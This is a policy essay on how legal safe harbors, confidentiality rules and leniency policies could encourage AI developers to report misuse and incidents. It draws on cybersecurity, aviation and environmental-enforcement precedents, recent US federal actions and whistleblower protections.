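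*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others to describe how the threat of litigation can hamper responses to security breaches. After a breach, lawyers often direct the investigation so that legal privilege will keep the findings out of court. To preserve the privilege, they may tell investigators not to recommend improvements, withhold the findings from most staff, and refuse to give insurers or regulators anything in writing. Wei and Heim cite the study as a warning that firms may deliberately keep fewer records, which would make reporting requirements less useful.

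The lawyers have reason to be cautious. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs an outside investigator's report on the theft of its customers' data. The bank had shared the report with regulators, which made it harder to argue that it was prepared only for the lawsuit.

Publicity and candor conflict less than these two studies suggest, because they matter for different parts of a report. The security officers responded mainly to breaches becoming public, whereas the lawyers suppressed written analysis of what caused them. A misuse law could make the type and scale of each incident public and protect the explanation of what went wrong. Some conflict would remain, because other developers need that explanation to fix the same weakness.

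### What each kind of protection does

Legislators have five main ways to protect a company that reports.

| Protection | What it prevents | Example | What others can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from public-records law | Journalists and rivals requesting the report | California's SB 53 | Regulators can use the report, and plaintiffs can ask a court for it |
| Limit on use in enforcement | An agency using the report to punish the sender | Aviation's confidential reporting system | The agency can act on evidence from elsewhere |
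| Limit on use in court | Plaintiffs using the report as evidence | The 2022 law on critical infrastructure | Plaintiffs can use the company's other records |
| Reduced penalty | Part of the fine | The Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy | The agency can recover what the company gained by breaking the law |
| Immunity | Lawsuits over the act of reporting | The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Victims can sue over the incident itself |

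The only protection SB 53 gives developers is an exemption from public-records law, which covers incident reports, developers' assessments of the risks from using models internally, and employees' reports. The law does not stop the attorney general from using a developer's report against the developer, or a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy.

The law on critical infrastructure, known as CIRCIA, goes much further. Operators will have 72 hours to report to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, once CISA's final rule takes effect. The statute, available on GovInfo, bars lawsuits based solely on the filing of a report. Plaintiffs also can't use the report as evidence or obtain it through discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit get each other's documents. The same protection covers drafts and other records the company made for the "sole purpose" of preparing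 the report.

The words "sole purpose" keep the underlying facts available in litigation. If a similar law had applied to OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account, the employees' messages of June 2025 would still be open to discovery, because the employees were debating what to do about a user, not drafting a report. A later report to a regulator on why the company made no referral would be protected. The families could use the original records, but not that report, to prove what the staff knew.

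CIRCIA's wording does not fully solve the problem that Schwarcz and colleagues found. If engineers write an analysis to fix a weakness, and the company then attaches it to its report, the analysis had two purposes, so plaintiffs can probably get it. Lawyers would therefore still want it to be short. A misuse law could protect one root-cause analysis for each incident, provided that the developer gives the regulator the whole document and preserves the logs and messages behind it. Plaintiffs would lose a convenient summary but could still get the underlying evidence.

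Protecting developers from only some of the costs of reporting may not lead them to report. Suppose a public report would cost a developer $2 million in bad press, $2.5 million in lawsuits and $500,000 in staff time, while staying silent has an expected cost of $600,000. An exemption from public-records law removes the cost of bad press, but reporting still costs $3 million, so the developer stays silent. Reporting becomes cheaper than silence only if the law also removes the cost of the lawsuits.

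Developers also need protection from lawsuits by the people they report, and this is easier to justify. A customer can't sue an American bank for filing a suspicious activity report, and platforms have similar protection for reports to the CyberTipline unless they act with malice or recklessness. Without such a rule, a developer might not report a threatening user for fear that the user would turn out to be innocent and sue. Victims could still sue a developer for ignoring a threat.

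### Aviation's reporting system

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The following year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and soon handed it to NASA, which does not regulate airlines.

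NASA removes names from the reports before sharing their contents. The FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA finds out some other way. Pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years don't qualify for this waiver.

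The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports and has revealed hazards that no other source had, according to Wei and Heim. They credit the removal of names, the limits on enforcement, NASA's independence and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early for its success. But the same approach failed on the railroads. Only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined NASA's confidential system for reporting close calls on trains, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

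Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to reveal technical details. Labor unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs, barely exist in the AI industry. A close partnership between developers and the government could also lead officials to protect the industry instead of the public.

Anonymity is also harder to provide than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a report that describes a model's safeguards in any detail will identify the company. Police also need the name of anyone accused in a misuse report.

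The aviation model fits the developer's own mistakes better. A reviewer who wrongly closes an alert about a scammer is much like a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude. Other developers could learn from the reviewer's account without knowing the reviewer's or the user's name. Such reports could go to a body that does not punish developers, such as NIST, while referrals of dangerous users go to the police.

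### Whether a regulator should receive the reports

In the nine industries that Wei and Heim reviewed, regulators usually run the systems to which companies must report incidents. Agencies without regulatory powers tend to run the systems meant to help people learn from incidents, and people trust these agencies more because they can't impose penalties. They may also be more willing to receive reports of failures, since a regulator can look incompetent if it collects many such reports about the industry it oversees.

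Legal protection probably matters a lot to individuals. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from discovery. The survey measured intentions rather than behavior, and a company with a legal department may respond differently. Wei and Heim also cite research in which people worried about reprisals even when reporting anonymously, so a promise of confidentiality doesn't always remove that fear.

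Reports to a body with enforcement powers can have benefits of their own. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to notify state attorneys general of breaches reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Vaaler and Greenwood found no effect on breach counts, but this does not contradict Kesari's result, because more disclosure inflates those counts. If Kesari is right, sending every misuse report to an agency that can't punish anyone would give up some deterrence.

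Kesari also found that companies exploited gaps in the rules. Many states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report these breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. A safe harbor also needs careful wording, because companies' lawyers will look for the most generous reading.

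In January 2025, a subcommittee advising India's government proposed a national database of AI incidents to focus on reducing harm rather than penalizing those who report. It suggested that CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, could run the database. But CERT-In also enforces a rule that companies must report cyber incidents within six hours, and breaking that rule can lead to a prison sentence. A company might reasonably wonder whether CERT-In would keep the database separate from its enforcement work. The FAA avoided this problem by having NASA run its reporting system.

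### Whether leniency improves conduct

The best evidence on leniency comes from environmental law. Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that report their own violations. If a company finds a violation through its own systematic audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly, the EPA can waive the entire punitive part of the fine. If the company meets the other conditions but found the violation by chance, the EPA reduces that part by 75%. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify.

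In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel compared facilities that disclosed violations under this policy with facilities that did not. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Leniency therefore seems to complement the threat of discovery rather than replace it, as the theory of self-reporting predicts.

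Companies that used the policy also committed to policing themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to see which ones kept that commitment. Facilities were more likely to keep it if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep it.

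The two studies measure different effects of threats, so their findings are compatible. Pressure from regulators produces more confessions, while a commitment made under direct threat is less likely to change how a company operates. An increase in misuse reports after a government crackdown would therefore be weak evidence that developers had improved their safeguards.

In a third study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities that disclosed violations later complied better and improved their environmental performance. This suggests that regulators were right to shift their attention away from these facilities. Selection may explain part of the improvement, though. A factory whose new manager has decided to clean it up may both disclose violations and improve, whether or not the EPA offers a penalty discount.

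In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico found that the violations companies disclosed under the EPA's policy were typically minor compared with those the agency discovered itself. Many of the disclosed violations concerned paperwork. A safe harbor for AI developers could likewise attract many trivial reports while the embarrassing cases stay hidden.

These results support combining a discount with audits of developers' records. A developer that has repeatedly failed to report should get a smaller discount or none, since companies with poor compliance records were the least likely to keep their promises. The evidence comes from factories, where inspectors can measure emissions. Developers will be even more tempted to make symbolic promises if a regulator can't check whether their safeguards have improved.

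### Federal offers of leniency in late 2026

American policy has moved quickly from threats to leniency. In October 2026 the White House's task force demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately, and the administration embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety (Eastland, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). In November the task force advised agencies to be more lenient with companies that come forward.

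In its November advice, the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. Accounts differ on which companies would benefit. Emergent, a software vendor's site, describes the advice as relief for AI companies. A newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The task force also asked for clearer and less duplicative reporting rules, which is reasonable because Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements for cyber incidents across 22 agencies.

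The narrower reading is more likely. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, connects the legal protection with operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, and treats national standards for AI developers' incident reports as a separate subject. On this reading, the advice would protect a bank that a hacker attacked, but not necessarily the developer whose model the hacker used.

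President Trump followed this advice with a memorandum in early December. It gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats by easing companies' liability, as Stan reports in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (2026). In November, 12 months was the minimum length of the relief rather than the deadline for agencies. A company that reports before agencies act can't be sure what protection it will get.

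A Korean article based on Bloomberg's reporting, 정 (2026), *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, adds that the memorandum covers incidents companies have no legal duty to disclose. Companies remain responsible for repairing the damage and preventing a recurrence. The administration wants to extend the protections of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on December 11.

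That law matters to developers that warn each other about hackers. In *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, Constantin (2026) explains that the law lets businesses exchange information about threats by shielding their defensive monitoring from wiretapping and surveillance rules. If it lapses, lawyers may hold up warnings that developers now send within hours. Even if Congress renews it, the law would not protect a warning about a user planning a shooting, because it covers only cybersecurity threats.

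The Justice Department's December 3 guidance is more cautious. According to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, it creates no new legal duties but explains how prosecutors will judge companies. Prosecutors may give credit for a sensible compliance program even if it failed to prevent misconduct. Detecting a problem in time to fix it, and then reporting it, "can strongly support a finding that the program was working effectively."

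Prosecutors will also consider willful blindness, so a company that chose not to look can't count on ignorance as a defense. This weakens the incentive to monitor less, but only where the company itself might face criminal charges, and a developer rarely commits a crime when a customer misuses its model. Unlike the EPA's policy, the guidance also guarantees no specific reduction in penalties, so it is hard for a company to estimate how much it would benefit from disclosing.

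### Negligence and late reports

A safe harbor can excuse negligence. If a developer has known for a year that a simple trick defeats its safeguards, and thousands of pensioners lose money as a result, reporting the misuse promptly should not remove its liability to them.

The law can avoid this by protecting the act of reporting but not the conduct that made the report necessary. A regulator could reduce the fine for a weak safeguard but leave victims free to sue. It could also recover whatever the developer saved by neglecting the problem, as the EPA does. Suppose a developer saved $3 million by understaffing a review team and faces an additional $10 million penalty. With a 75% discount on the penalty, it would pay $5.5 million, including the $3 million it saved. With full immunity, it would pay nothing and profit by $3 million from its neglect.

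Late and false reports should lose protection. The EPA allows 21 days and the ASRS waiver allows ten, and either limit stops a company from waiting to see whether anyone finds out. For misuse, the period should start when the mandatory reporting period starts and be no longer. A developer that leaves out the worst fact, as Cruise did when it omitted that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian, should be treated as if it had never reported.

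A developer should not lose safe-harbor protection for an honest mistake. A first report filed within 24 hours will contain errors, and a developer that fears losing protection over a wrong estimate will write as little as possible. The penalty should apply to statements the developer knew were false and to errors it discovered but did not correct.

### What victims and the public should still learn

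Secrecy can hide a pattern of harm from its victims. Wei and Heim cite manufacturers that used confidential settlements and broad court orders to keep product defects from the public. If ten groups of fraud victims each report the same trick to the same developer, each group might never learn about the other nine. Secrecy can also shield a regulator that received all ten reports and did nothing.

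The regulator could publish a short summary of each confidential report after, say, 90 days, giving the type of misuse, the approximate number of victims, the developer's response and whether the developer had received earlier warnings. By then the developer should have fixed the weakness, and police would have had time to approach a suspect. Police could ask for an extension, up to a limit.

The summary should usually name the developer. Omitting the name would offer little secrecy in such a small industry and would prevent customers from comparing companies. Naming developers weakens the promise of confidentiality and will probably discourage some voluntary reports, but it still seems justified when a mandatory report concerns serious harm. Outsiders would rarely learn about near misses without developers' reports, however, so combined figures for the whole industry may be the most that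 a regulator can publish without causing developers to stop reporting them.

Victims should not have to wait for the summary. If a developer can identify people who are still sending money to a fraudster, someone has to tell them while they can still stop paying. The notice needs only the facts that concern them, so it can leave out how the fraudster got past the safeguards.

### Users' private conversations

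Confidentiality protects users as well as developers, because a misuse report can expose things that the user told nobody else. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and a report that includes a full chat history would give all of this to the police. Without an exemption from public-records law, a journalist or a former spouse might be able to obtain the file.

The Heritage Foundation (2021), a conservative think tank, proposed that companies report cyber breaches to the federal government without fear of punishment, and that the reports be anonymized and limited to necessary data to protect privacy. This approach suits misuse reports to a regulator, which rarely needs the user's name. Police do need the name, so reports to them have to protect privacy by limiting the other information they include.

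In the earlier example, two rounds of review left 97 reports, of which 20 concerned innocent users. Suppose each account contains 300 conversations, five of them relevant. Sending full histories would give the police 29,100 conversations, including 6,000 from innocent users. Sending only the relevant ones would give them 485, including 100 from innocent users. The developer could preserve the rest for a year, and police who wanted more would have to get a warrant.

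Excerpts can mislead. A threat looks different if the user wrote in an earlier conversation that it was dialogue for a play. Reviewers should have to include anything they saw that points to innocence, even if it makes the report longer. The law should also stop police from keeping a mistaken report indefinitely or using it to investigate unrelated minor offenses. For example, a user who admits to smoking cannabis in a conversation flagged for possible violence should not face a drug charge as a result.

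Telling users about a report would let them correct mistakes, but could also warn a suspect. A delayed notice is a reasonable compromise. Once police close a case without charges, the user would learn that a report existed and could ask for its deletion. Some users would find the news upsetting, but without it they couldn't challenge the record.

### Outside researchers

All these protections concern companies that choose to report, or at least know they should. But independent researchers discovered some of the 2026 breakouts before the companies disclosed them, according to Reuters in The Express Tribune.

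Researchers who test for misuse have to do what a misuser would do. For example, someone checking whether a chatbot will write a phishing campaign has to ask for one. The developer may ban the researcher's account, and its terms may allow it to sue. A duty to report credible attempts at misuse could also lead the developer to give the researcher's name to the police.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Criminals could also claim to be researchers, so such a promise needs conditions. The conditions could require researchers to register projects in advance with the developer or an independent body, avoid real targets, and disclose dangerous findings privately before publishing them. The developer's reviewers could then check a suspicious account against the register.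 Registration with the developer alone would not work well, since a company could refuse the researchers most likely to embarrass it.

### Employees and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees can see things that outside researchers cannot, including cases their company decided not to report. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain staff who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. It protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act on them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

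These protections have two large gaps. They cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they may not cover an engineer on another team who notices a problem. They also apply only when the danger is catastrophic, so a fraud reviewer whose manager keeps rejecting referrals would usually have to rely on general employment law.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell a protected warning from a breach of confidence. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

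The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can raise a genuine safety concern and also share information that a reasonable policy protects. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the policy allowed, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar conduct from others. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee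 anyway for legitimate reasons. But METR, a private organization, is not among the recipients the law lists, so disclosures to it would probably not be protected.

Legislators could add approved outside evaluators to that list. The protection should cover information an evaluator needs to judge a danger, but not model weights or users' identities. Without that exclusion, an employee could lawfully pass on private conversations that a reporting law is supposed to keep from people who do not need to see them.
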